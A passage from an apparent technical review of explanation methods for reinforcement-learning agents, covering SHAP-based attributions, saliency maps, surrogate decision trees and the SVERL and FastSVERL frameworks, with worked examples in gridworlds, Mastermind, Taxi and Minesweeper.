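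The drone study shows in more detail how such an explanation works. In it, He and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly to a target 70 metres away without hitting stones. Its policy received a depth image, which shows how far away things are, and six measurements: horizontal and vertical distance to the target, angle to the target, horizontal and vertical speed, and turning speed. It output continuous commands for those three speeds. About 75% of flights succeeded.

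He and colleagues used Deep SHAP to explain each command, with a single reference input instead of a set of recorded states. The reference input combined a depth image without obstacles and the measurements of a drone that had just taken off, with the target straight ahead. For this input, the policy commanded a horizontal speed of 3.71 metres per second and a slight right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. Each score therefore helps explain why a command differed from these values.

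The researchers showed which parts of the image mattered by weighting the activation map of each visual feature by its SHAP score, much as Grad-CAM does with gradients. A program also turned the commands into phrases. At the first step of one flight, the explanation was that the drone would slow down and turn right because of its angle to the target. At step 53, it would slow down, climb and turn right because the network had detected the edges of a stone.

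The phrase "slow down" depends heavily on the reference. At the first step, the drone had presumably barely begun to move. The program used "slow down" because the commanded speed was below the reference command of 3.71 metres per second, regardless of the drone's current speed. If the reference had been a drone hovering in front of a stone, the program might have described the same command as speeding up.

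Across 20 flights and 2,858 steps, the angle to the target had the highest average score for steering. The score also tended to rise with the angle, as expected if the drone was turning towards its target. But He and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made sense. They did not change an input in flight to see whether the drone responded as the scores implied. They also flew a real drone around a tree, but this tested a retrained controller, not the explanations. They acknowledge that some explanations didn't make sense and that attributions do not show how a network combines its features.

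### ReShap

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, tried to turn deep policies into rules that people can follow. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, and on Lunar Lander. For the Atari agents, an image-processing network reduced each stack of four frames to 16 numbers. For Lunar Lander, they used the game's eight physical measurements, such as height and vertical speed.

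They ran each Atari agent for 1,000 episodes and recorded the features and the action at every step. They computed SHAP scores for the recorded states, then trained three simpler models, called surrogates, to predict the agent's action from the features. The surrogates were a decision tree, which tests one feature after another; logistic regression, which computes a probability for each action; and linear regression, whose output is rounded to the nearest action number.

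Qian and colleagues trained the surrogates on every recorded state and used the SHAP scores only to describe which features mattered. Removing the SHAP step would leave the surrogates unchanged, so their performance is not evidence that the scores are accurate. An earlier method, SILVER, had instead used Shapley values to select states near the boundary between two actions.

Qian and colleagues give the on-manifold formula and explain that simply masking features could produce unrealistic states. But in describing their method, they don't say which SHAP estimator they used or how they estimated which states match the known features. This matters because the SHAP package's usual default is off-manifold. If they used Kernel SHAP with its current defaults, each explanation would also have kept only ten of the 16 features.

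The Atari features have no stated meaning. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can check each comparison without learning whether it concerns a ghost, a pellet or a wall. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to put this into words, and its explanation repeated that feature 13 had exceeded its threshold. The tree also needs the original image-processing network to compute its inputs, so it doesn't replace the part of the agent that is hardest to understand.

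In Lunar Lander, where the features have meanings, vertical speed had the largest average SHAP score for all three agents, which is plausible because the craft has to land gently. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the Atari features lack meaning and suggest using vision-language models to find more understandable ones.

They tested the surrogates by letting them play. These are the surrogates' returns as percentages of the original agent's return:

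| Game | Original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
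| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the Atari games because they chose the same action at every step, which any surrogate can copy perfectly. Linear regression did badly because it treats action numbers as quantities, so firing the main engine becomes a midpoint between firing the left and right engines. Averages of action numbers are meaningless for the same reason.

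Qian and colleagues also measured fidelity, the percentage of states in which a surrogate and the original agent choose the same action. For the Lunar Lander DQN, the tree had a fidelity of 78.0% but earned less than half of the agent's return. Logistic regression had a lower fidelity, 73.0%, but earned almost twice the agent's return. A surrogate that earns a much higher return than the original agent may be a better controller, but it explains the original's behavior poorly. These figures also show that how often a surrogate matches the agent's individual actions is a poor predictor of how well it performs over a whole landing.

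The fidelity and return figures come from the full trees, but the paper's diagrams are cut off after three tests for legibility. A full tree could have too many branches for anyone to follow as a whole.

In a study of the Ms. Pac-Man tree, fifty people answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response times and trust ratings. The task measures whether people can follow a decision tree, not whether they understand the deep policy or can use SHAP scores. The researchers describe no comparison group that received another kind of explanation.

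The questions don't match the published tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, so nobody could trace a path through it from those values. The participants may have seen an earlier version. If so, their answers and trust ratings concern a different surrogate from the one whose fidelity and return the paper reports.

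## What is lost when a decision is explained as a single prediction

The complaint by Gajcin and Dusparic that the causes of an agent's decision can lie in its past or its future is fair but too broad to test. It combines several narrower complaints, which apply to different methods and different agents:

- A feature can influence an action without affecting the return.
- An attribution for a value estimate ignores how the agent's behaviour would change if it lost a feature.
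- A method that alters only the current frame can miss information that the agent remembers from earlier frames.
- The typical states that replace hidden features come from the agent's own play, so they change when its policy changes.

### Influence on the action and effect on the return

In the 2023 version of the road-sign example by Beechey and colleagues, the car turns left if it sees a sign and right if it doesn't. The two routes are equally short, so the sign affects the action but not the return.

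Some invented numbers make the gap easier to see. Suppose that without the sign the car picks a direction at random, so the sign raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 1. The sign's score for turning left is then 0.5. Its effect on the return, which here is minus the cost of the route, depends on where the roads lead:

| Cost of left route | Cost of right route | Sign's score for turning left | Expected return without the sign | Return with the sign | Effect of the sign on the return |
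|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.5 | −12 | −10 | +2 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.5 | −12 | −14 | −2 |

The score is the same in every row because it depends only on the policy, so nobody could tell from it whether the sign is useless, helpful or harmful.

Supervised learning has a version of this problem, since a feature can change a wine model's prediction without making it more accurate. Beechey and colleagues describe work by Covert and colleagues, who divided a model's accuracy, rather than its prediction, among its features. This is fairly easy because it requires only the right answer for each wine. In reinforcement learning, one has to follow the consequences of losing the feature through the agent's later decisions to the end of the episode.

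An attribution for the best action may not even rank features correctly by how much they contribute to the agent's performance. Beechey and colleagues show this in Gridworld-C, a small board on which an agent moves north, south, east or west and knows its position from two coordinates, x and y. In one square, x contributes more than y to the probability of choosing north, the best move, but the two contribute equally to performance because x also makes the worst move, east, more likely. In another square, x and y contribute equally to the probability of the best move, but y contributes more to performance.

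This can happen because a score for one action leaves out how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Suppose three moves have returns of 8, 6 and 0. An agent that observes only x picks the best move with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4, for an expected return of 4.8. An agent that observes only y picks the best and the middle move with probability 0.5 each, so it picks the best move less often but has a higher expected return of 7.

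These are toy problems, but the Amidar experiments suggest the same for a trained network. When Atrey and colleagues tampered with the displayed score, the agent's total reward changed, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. An action's saliency map is therefore poor evidence of how much the agent's success depends on a feature, even when the map is accurate for that action.

### Value estimates with the policy held fixed

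Explaining the critic instead of the actor doesn't solve this, even though the critic's output is a forecast of the return. Beechey and colleagues show why with an even simpler board, Gridworld-A, which has four squares in two rows and a goal beyond the upper row. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. North is the best move in every square. The agent needs two moves from the lower row, so the Q-value of going north there is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. It needs one move from the upper row, so the Q-value there is 9. Each episode starts in one of the two lower squares with equal probability, so the agent visits all four squares equally often.

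Now take the lower square with x = 1 and y = 1. When a coordinate is missing, the explainer averages the Q-values of all the squares that match what remains:

| Known coordinates | Squares that match | Average Q-value for north |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | All four | 8.5 |
| x = 1 | One lower, one upper | 8.5 |
| y = 1 | Both lower | 8 |
| Both | This square only | 8 |

Adding y lowers the average by 0.5, whether y is added before or after x. The Shapley formula therefore gives y a score of −0.5 and x a score of 0. But the agent would still go north and collect 8 from this square even if it knew neither coordinate, so the true effect of y on the return is 0.

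The arithmetic is correct. The −0.5 measures how much an observer should lower a forecast of the agent's return after learning that the agent is in the lower row. But all the Q-values in the table are for an agent that sees both coordinates. The explainer hides y from the forecast but not from the agent, so it doesn't account for what the agent would do without y. Likewise, a saliency map of the critic shows how blurring a patch changes the forecast for an agent that will keep seeing unblurred frames.

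In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the opposite error occurs. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent. Losing earns −1 and drawing earns 0, and the agent can't win. The opponent has two Os in a line, and the agent must block the third square or lose. Each of the nine squares is a feature. Since this agent always draws, its value estimate is 0 in every state it visits. Any average of zeros is zero, so every square gets a score of 0, including the two with the threatening Os.

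Yet the agent needs to see those two squares to know where to block. Only one of the six empty squares blocks the line, so an agent that chose among them at random would lose five times out of six, for an expected return of about −0.83 instead of 0. The value estimate can't show this, because it already assumes that the agent will see the threat and respond to it.

A value score can have the opposite sign from the effect on the return. For example, the can-collecting robot's critic might predict a return of 10 when the battery is high and 6 when it is low (these numbers are invented). If the two are equally common, the average is 8, so a reading of "low" scores −2. But the robot uses that reading to decide to recharge. If it would otherwise keep searching half the time, and its expected return would fall to 4, the reading adds 2. An engineer who removed the battery gauge because it had the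 most negative score would therefore lower the robot's return.

Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their two main examples for simplicity. Few real problems have a policy that never changes, as in Gridworld-A, or a value that never changes, as in noughts and crosses. They therefore also built a random gridworld with 80 states and compared the value scores with the features' effects on performance in every state. The two kinds of score differed persistently, so the mismatch isn't limited to the hand-picked cases. However, a random gridworld can't show how often the mismatch would mislead someone working on a real system such as a power grid.

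### What the agent remembers

A recurrent policy updates its memory at every step and uses it to choose the next action, as *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained have such a memory, but their blurring method alters only the current frame.

An invented example shows what this can miss. An agent walks down a corridor and, at step 0, passes a light that is either green or red. At step 10 it comes to a fork, where it should turn left if the light was green and right if it was red. Nothing else in the corridor depends on the colour. The trained agent turns left with probability 0.98 after a green light and 0.02 after a red one.

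By step 10 the light has left the screen, so a saliency map of that frame may highlight the fork but can't highlight the light. At step 0 the light is visible, and blurring it might change what the agent stores in memory. But the method records only the action at step 0, when the agent walks straight ahead regardless of the colour. The light therefore scores about zero in all eleven maps, although it determines which way the agent turns. The critic's maps may not show the colour's importance either, because green and red lead to equal rewards.

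Finding the cause requires changing the light in frame 0, rerunning the network on all eleven frames, and reading its output at step 10. The probability of turning left then falls from 0.98 to 0.02.

Shapley values can handle this case if the list of features goes back far enough. *TimeSHAP* (2020), a method for explaining recurrent networks, considers two ways of extending the list. One treats the whole memory as a single extra feature. In the corridor example, if the two colours are equally common, the average probability of turning left is 0.5, so the memory gets a score of 0.48. This shows that something in the past mattered, but not what. *TimeSHAP* adopts the other way, which hides and restores parts of the entire input sequence. Frame 0 then gets the 0.48, or the light can get it if the features are separate objects within frames. Since *TimeSHAP* builds on Kernel SHAP and aims to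 keep the properties that Lundberg and Lee required, the problem is which inputs researchers choose to vary, not Shapley's mathematics.

When an agent's actions affect what it sees next, rerunning a recorded sequence with an altered frame may show it later frames that it would not have reached. If an altered light made the agent stop at step 3, it would never see the recorded frames for steps 4 to 10. The replay works in the corridor because the agent walks the same path after either colour. In Pong, changing an early frame might move the paddle and so change every later frame. The game would then have to be restarted from the altered frame, which requires a simulator and mixes the effect of what the agent remembers with the effect of where its different actions have taken it.

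### Does the Pong agent ignore the ball?

Greydanus and colleagues took the low saliency of the ball in Pong as a sign of a memorised routine. They wrote that the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent require "minimal frame-wise attention". This is a narrower claim than saying the agent ignores the ball, because it leaves open how much the agent uses earlier frames.

The network receives only one frame at a time, so it can only get the ball's direction from memory. An agent that tracks the ball and one that follows a memorised routine could therefore both produce a saliency map that doesn't highlight the ball.

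Blurring the ball in the latest frame, then in the last two, five and twenty frames, could distinguish an agent that tracks the ball from one that doesn't use it. The tracker's play should get worse as the blur reaches further back, while the other agent should play equally well throughout.

Another study gives some support to the original reading. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, compressed recurrent policies by forcing the memory and the observations into a small number of discrete categories. In the resulting finite-state machine, each observation moves the machine from one memory state to another, and each memory state has an action attached. A machine with three memory states and ten kinds of observation played Pong perfectly.

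Three memory states can't store the ball's position and direction in any detail, so perfect play in this version of Pong doesn't require an elaborate memory. That makes a short, fixed routine more plausible. But the ten kinds of observation may distinguish positions of the ball, and the machine would then still depend on observations of the ball. The compact policy's perfect play also doesn't prove that Greydanus and colleagues' agent used so little memory, since a network can store more than it needs.

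In a preliminary test of memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's memory vector by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, the policy output changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The role of memory was less clear in Space Invaders.

The timing fits an agent that uses remembered information about the ball when it has to hit it. But Greydanus and colleagues point out that the policy might be especially sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. To check, one could apply the same 1% reduction to the features that the network extracts from the current frame. If both changes had their largest effect just before contact, the peak would be weak evidence that the agent relies on memory in particular.

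The test also can't identify what the memory contains, because it weakens every entry at once. And a low score doesn't show that memory is unimportant. In the corridor, if shrinking the memory by 1% reduced the agent's preference for left by the same proportion, the probability of turning left would drop only from 0.980 to about 0.979, but erasing the memory of the light would lower it to 0.5.

The objection about memory therefore applies to blurring a single frame of a recurrent agent's input, and it weakens the best-known interpretation of a Pong saliency map. It barely applies to feed-forward agents, such as those that Atrey and colleagues tested.

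### A background made of the agent's own states

The 2025 version of Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example helps show how much SHAP scores depend on the states an agent visits. A car passes two signs. The first points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. The car turns right at the first and left at the second, so it turns right at half the junctions it visits.

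At the first sign, the probability of turning right is 1 when both features are known and 0.5 when neither is. Either feature alone identifies the sign on this route, so on-manifold filling gives direction and distance 0.25 each.

Now suppose that another car behaves identically at these two signs but takes a route that also passes a third one, which points left and gives 10 miles. It turns left there. Only one of the three junctions now leads to a right turn, and a distance of 10 miles no longer identifies the first sign. The scores for the same right turn at the same sign are different:

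| Signs on the route | Right turn, nothing known | Right turn, only distance known | Right turn, direction known | Score for direction | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The car still responds to the first sign in the same way. Off-manifold filling also has this problem. If the network uses only the direction, distance scores 0 on both routes, but the score for direction still rises from 0.50 to 0.67 because the car turns right less often overall.

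This makes it risky to compare SHAP scores between agents, or between stages of one agent's training. If a feature's score doubles, the agent may have come to rely on it more, or it may have started to visit different states. Using one fixed set of background states for both agents rules out the second explanation, but some of those states may be unfamiliar to one of the agents, and its outputs for them may not be meaningful.

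The dependence on the agent's own play also means that, with on-manifold filling, a feature's signed scores average to zero however important the feature is. The average is taken over all the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove this for both action probabilities and value estimates. In the example, direction and distance each get −0.25 for turning right at the second sign, so each feature's average over the two signs is exactly zero. Averaging the absolute scores avoids this, but no longer shows whether the feature raised or lowered the probability or value.

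A feature that never varies in the agent's experience also gets a score of zero in every state, because learning its value rules nothing out. The fixed no-fly zone in the air traffic study would be an example. Its score of zero wouldn't mean that the agent would cope if the no-fly zone moved.

The appropriate background also changes during training as the policy changes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains networks to estimate Shapley values, which requires samples of the states that the current policy visits. However, an agent's stored training data come largely from earlier versions of its policy. The paper therefore tests importance sampling, which gives more weight to stored data that the current policy would be likely to produce. It also tests updating the explanation networks alongside the agent. The results suggest that this can keep the explanations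 up to date as the policy changes, provided the updates are fast enough to follow large shifts.

### What a one-step explanation gets right

There is a good argument that borrowed attribution methods can explain sequential decisions at least partly. If a policy has no memory, the past can influence its choice only through traces in the current state, such as a blue key the agent picked up earlier. An attribution over that state therefore covers everything that can affect the action at that moment.

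The same defence works for a recurrent policy if the explainer counts the memory as part of the input. A single score for the whole memory is then a complete but not very informative explanation of the present step.

A complete list of what influences the current action can still leave out what a person wants to know. Suppose the agent in the corridor has no memory but has learned to walk along the left wall after a green light and along the right wall after a red one. At the fork, it turns towards the nearer wall. An accurate saliency map at step 10 will highlight the agent's position and not the light, because the light now affects the action only through that position. Someone who asks why the agent turned left may be satisfied with "because it was near the left wall", or may want to know why it was there, which requires going back to the light at step 0.

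Future events can't cause a decision, so they can influence an agent only through what it learned in training. A value estimate summarises the rewards that the agent can expect, so an attribution for that estimate takes the future into account, but only as a single total. A value of 8 could stand for two moves at −1 each and a goal worth 10, as in Gridworld-A, or for eight separate rewards of 1. Dividing the 8 among the coordinates doesn't recover the events that make it up.

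Beechey and colleagues became more favourable to value attributions between their two papers. In 2023 they presented the zero attributions in noughts and crosses as a failure. In 2025 they called the same result correct as an explanation of predictions, because no square helps to forecast the outcome when every game ends in a draw. They also reclassified earlier applications of SHAP. They described those that explained a value function, including the work on power grids, as explaining predictions while treating the features as independent. They classed the work of Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla on traffic lights as an explanation of behaviour, but objected that it doesn't specify which states its averages cover.

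This diagnosis is better than the earlier one. The scores in Gridworld-A and noughts and crosses accurately describe forecasts, and they mislead only people who read them as effects on the return. The complaint about value estimates therefore still holds as a rule for interpreting scores, and the complaint about background states as a condition on comparing them. The failure to find the light in the corridor is more serious, because even a careful reading of the eleven maps would not reveal it.

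The gap between influencing an action and affecting the return also can't be closed by careful reading, but single-step scores can sometimes supply part of the answer. In the second row of the road-sign table, the sign scores +0.5 for turning left and −0.5 for turning right. The two turns lead to returns of −10 and −14. Multiplying each score by the matching return and adding the results gives

(0.5 × −10) + (−0.5 × −14) = −5 + 7 = 2

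which is exactly the sign's effect on the return. The calculation works because Shapley values are additive and the expected return is a weighted sum of the action probabilities.

The calculation needs accurate returns for every action, including those the agent rarely takes and has little training data about. A Q-network estimates these returns, but an A3C agent's critic outputs only the state value V. The calculation also assumes that the car loses the sign at one junction, passes that junction once, and sees normally everywhere else. If the sign were missing at every junction, each wrong turn would lead to further decisions made without it, and one would have to follow the car to its destination.

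## Shapley values that measure effects on return

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues proposed Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), a method that follows the agent to the end of the episode. It uses the same Shapley formula as SHAP but can apply it to the return that the agent would collect if it could see only some of the features.

### Three characteristic functions

The 2025 version of the framework, also by Beechey and colleagues, has separate characteristic functions for behaviour, predictions and outcomes. If s is the state to explain and C is the set of known features, they are:

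Behaviour: π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | known features) × π(a | s′)

Prediction: V_C(s) = Σ p(s′ | known features) × V(s′)

Outcome: v_C(s) = the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C in s and π in every other state

The behaviour and prediction functions are the on-manifold averages already described for policies and value functions. The outcome function goes further and measures what the agent earns by acting on partial information. The calculation has five steps:

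1. Choose a state and a set of features to hide there.
2. Find the states the agent visits that match the features still known. Average the agent's action probabilities over them, giving more weight to states it visits more often.
3. Have the agent use these averaged probabilities whenever it is in the chosen state, and its original policy everywhere else.
4. Measure the expected return from the chosen state.
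5. Repeat this for every set of features and put the returns into the Shapley formula.

The averaging in step 2 needs a justification because a trained policy doesn't specify what the agent would do with a feature missing. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that see only the known features, the averaged one is closest to the original in mean squared error. The outcome score therefore measures how much return the agent would lose if it followed its original policy as closely as possible with less information. They also considered retraining the agent without the feature, but a retrained agent solves a different problem and may behave quite differently. Another option they considered was replacing the feature with a special "missing" value, but a network that wasn't trained on this value won't necessarily treat it as missing.

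The outcome function corrects both misleading value attributions discussed earlier. It gives every coordinate in Gridworld-A a score of zero, and in noughts and crosses it gives the highest scores to the two Os the agent has to block.

A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows how the three functions can give different results for the same feature. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. A wrong guess earns −1 and a correct one earns 0. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the correct position, so the code must be AB or BA. It tries BA next.

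The clue has large positive scores for behaviour, because it makes this guess more likely, and for outcome, because an agent that couldn't see it would be more likely to waste its guess. But its score for prediction is large and negative, because it lowers the expected return. Two codes are still possible, so the expected return is −0.5. If the clue had been 0, the code could only have been BB, and the expected return would have been 0.

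In another of Beechey and colleagues' games, the agent has two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each action the game ends with a probability of 0.5, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the dice then total at least 10. A die's prediction score is negative in exactly the states where the optimal policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction scores could help an agent decide what to change. This works for dice because the agent can re-roll a bad one, but it can't change a clue in Mastermind.

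### Hiding coordinates in one square

Gridworld-B is small enough to check by hand. It has two columns and four rows, with a gap in the left column just above the bottom square. The top row is the goal. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. A move into the gap or off the board also earns −1 and leaves the agent where it was.

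State 1 is the bottom left square, where the best move is east, around the gap. State 2 is the bottom right square, and states 3 and 4 are the two squares above it. The best move in states 2, 3 and 4 is north. An agent that starts in state 1 passes through all four states, and one that starts in state 2 passes through only the last three. The agent therefore spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of the others. It never visits the remaining square, in the left column above the gap.

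Suppose the agent is in state 1 and can see neither coordinate. Under its averaged policy, it goes north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. Going north fails because of the gap, so it needs seven attempts on average to reach state 2, from where it collects a return of 7. Its expected return from state 1 is 7 − 7 = 0. If it knows only that y = 1, it could be in state 1 or state 2. State 2 is twice as common, so it goes east with probability 1/3, needs three attempts on average and has an expected return of 7 − 3 = 4.

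Beechey and colleagues give these returns for the two bottom squares:

| Known coordinates | Chance of going east in state 1 | Return from state 1 | Chance of going north in state 2 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In state 1, x adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after y, so its Shapley value is 4. The y coordinate adds 4 if it comes first and nothing after x, so its value is 2.

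In state 2, y has a negative Shapley value. An agent that knows only y knows it is in the bottom row, where going east is sometimes right. This lowers its chance of going north from 6/7 to 2/3 and the return from 6.83 to 6.5. If the agent already knows x, adding y changes nothing. The Shapley value of y is the average of these two effects, −0.33 and 0, which is −0.17, while x gets +0.33.

The agent collects 7 with both coordinates and 7 with x alone, so removing only y does not change its return. The negative score for y comes entirely from the case in which x is hidden too. To learn what happens if one sensor fails, an engineer should compare the return with every feature to the return without that one, because the Shapley value also averages in many cases where other sensors have failed.

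### Hiding coordinates in every square

The local calculation hides features from the agent only in the chosen state. The global version, from the 2023 paper, hides the same features in every state. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with driving, where seeing an ambulance may matter greatly in a few situations, while road markings help a little almost everywhere. Someone deciding which parts of the road system to improve would therefore want a global score.

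An agent in state 1 that can't see either coordinate anywhere needs seven attempts on average to leave that square and then 7/6 attempts for each of states 2, 3 and 4. Its return is −7 − 3.5 + 10 = −0.5, compared with 0 in the local calculation. Repeating this for every state gives the following scores:

| State | Share of visits | Local score for x | Local score for y | Global score for x | Global score for y |
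|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The negative score for y in state 2 disappears because knowing y helps the agent in states 3 and 4, which it has to cross next. The local calculation leaves out this benefit because it always lets the agent see every feature in those states.

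Beechey and colleagues get one number per feature by averaging its global scores over all states, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. They report 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Applying their definition with the visit shares in the table gives about 0.86 and 0.36, so they may have used a different weighting for the published figures. Either way, x contributes more than twice as much as y.

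Both versions evaluate an agent that has lost information and hasn't been trained to act without it. A memoryless agent trained to cross this board without seeing its coordinates would go east about 29% of the time, because the gap greatly lowers the return from going north in state 1. Its return from state 1 would be about 2.3 instead of −0.5. SVERL therefore exaggerates the value of the coordinates for a designer who could retrain the agent without them, but it is suitable for measuring how much the existing agent relies on them.

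### Taxi

In Taxi, the agent drives around a five-by-five grid, collects a passenger from one of four stops and delivers them to their destination. Each action gives a reward of −1, a delivery adds 20, and trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place subtracts another 10. The features are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination.

Beechey and colleagues examined a state in which the taxi had not yet collected the passenger. The passenger's location had a large positive outcome score, while the destination had a negative one. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive towards the destination too early. Once the passenger was on board, both features were important to the return. Outcome scores can therefore show that a piece of information is harmful when the agent lacks other information it needs, an effect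 that value attributions don't measure.

The 2023 paper explained in detail why one of the taxi's coordinates mattered more than the other. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. They say that the original discussion was not entirely wrong, but that it considered only some of the combinations of features over which a Shapley value averages. Even the researchers who invented the method, working on a very simple game, had found a convincing explanation for scores attached to the wrong features. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the scores are correct or that the reader has understood them.

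### Minesweeper

In Minesweeper, it is harder to guess in advance which features matter. Beechey and colleagues used a four-by-four board with two hidden mines. Each of the 16 squares is a feature, and there are about 175,000 states. They computed scores for two successive positions in a game.

The square in column 4, row 2 had by far the highest outcome score in both positions. The researchers attribute this to the square's number, the only one that reveals exactly where the second mine is. That explains the second position, but in the first the square was still closed, so its number was hidden. The square more likely mattered there because the agent's input showed that it could still be opened, and opening it was the best move.

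In the second position, the two squares hiding mines had negative scores. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which here would end the game. They tested this by computing behaviour scores for the same squares, and found that this information raised the probability of opening the square in both positions.

The behaviour scores also resolved an apparent conflict between the hypothesis and the first position, where one mined square did not have a negative score. Seeing that square unopened made the agent somewhat more likely to open it, but much more likely to make the best move. This is a better use of attributions than the reading of the Taxi coordinates, because the researchers derived a prediction from one kind of score and checked it with another. However, both kinds depend on the same averaged policy, so the check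 wouldn't reveal a mistake in that policy.

### Learning to predict the scores

Exact SVERL is practical only for small problems. Each subset of features requires an average over the states, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, reaching about 69 billion for a game with 36 features. Outcome scores take especially long to compute because they require a separate expected return for every combination of state and subset.

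*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to predict the results of these calculations. Explaining an outcome takes three networks:

- The behaviour model predicts the agent's action probabilities when some features are hidden.
- The outcome model predicts the return if the agent acts on those probabilities in the state being explained and follows its original policy elsewhere.
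- The Shapley model takes a state and predicts the scores of all its features at once.

The behaviour model learns from states the agent has visited. Training hides a random set of features by replacing them with an impossible value, and the model learns to predict the agent's action probability in the original state. Suppose two equally common states look the same once a feature is hidden, and the agent goes left in one and right in the other. The model receives the same input for both, so it minimises its squared error by predicting 0.5 for left, which is the average SVERL needs. The model can handle the impossible value because it was trained with it, whereas the original policy was not. For prediction scores, a similar model learns the average value estimate.

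The outcome model is a value function with two extra inputs, the state being explained and the set of known features, so one network can cover all combinations of the two. It can be trained on new games played with the altered policy or on stored experience of the original agent. Using stored experience avoids playing new games, but it may contain few of the states that the altered policy would reach.

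The Shapley model learns a score for each feature. For any set of known features, it tries to make the sum of their scores as close as possible to the change in output or return from knowing that set. A final correction makes the total over all features exact by dividing the remaining difference equally among them. If the scores of three features should add up to 0.60 but add up to 0.54, the correction adds 0.02 to each.

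### Reusing old data and skipping a model

When the only data come from earlier versions of the policy, FastSVERL's importance sampling multiplies the training error for each stored state by a weight:

weight = probability of the stored action under the current policy ÷ its probability under the policy that took it

If the old policy took an action with probability 0.2 and the current one would take it with probability 0.8, the weight is 4. In Mastermind, weighting reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with fresh data. In Gridworld-B, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, but dividing them by their sum within each training batch gave better results than no weights.

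This formula may not do what it should. The correct weight would compare how often the current and old policies visit a state, but the paper substitutes a ratio of action probabilities. Suppose the old policy chose left with a probability of 0.2 and right with 0.8, and the current policy reverses these. The weights are 4 for left and 0.25 for right, and their average under the old policy is (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 0.25) = 1. The average is 1 for any pair of policies, as long as the old one sometimes takes every action the current one does. So, on average, the weights don't make a state count for more when the current policy visits it more often. The measured improvements may be real, but the derivation doesn't explain them.

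Another shortcut removes the behaviour model. To replace each average action probability used in training the Shapley model, FastSVERL samples one stored state that matches the known features and uses the agent's probability there. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the noise evens out over many training steps. For behaviour scores in the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact averages. It saved little for outcome scores, because most of the work there is training the outcome model. It also can't be combined with the version of the outcome model that learns from stored experience.

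### How accurate the approximations are

The main accuracy test used a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, for which the researchers could compute exact answers. The behaviour model, the outcome model and the Shapley model for outcomes all reached mean squared errors below 0.01. A typical error could therefore still be close to 0.1, which is large compared with many of the scores in Gridworld-B. Shapley models trained on approximate returns were also less accurate than those trained on exact ones, so errors accumulated.

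The researchers also checked behaviour and prediction scores on a Mastermind game with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, but they could not compute exact outcome scores for it. The evidence that FastSVERL measures effects on return accurately therefore comes only from the 53-state game and a gridworld with two features.

In the largest game, which had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, nobody could check accuracy. Training converged, and the number of updates it needed hardly changed between 24 and 36 features. For behaviour, the averaging model took about 1.2 million updates and the Shapley model about 0.7 million. That is encouraging about the amount of computation needed, but the Shapley model can converge to wrong answers because it learns to match the other models' predictions, whether or not those are right.

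The outcome results look less reassuring than the behaviour results:

| Features in the game | Final training loss, behaviour scores | Final training loss, outcome scores |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

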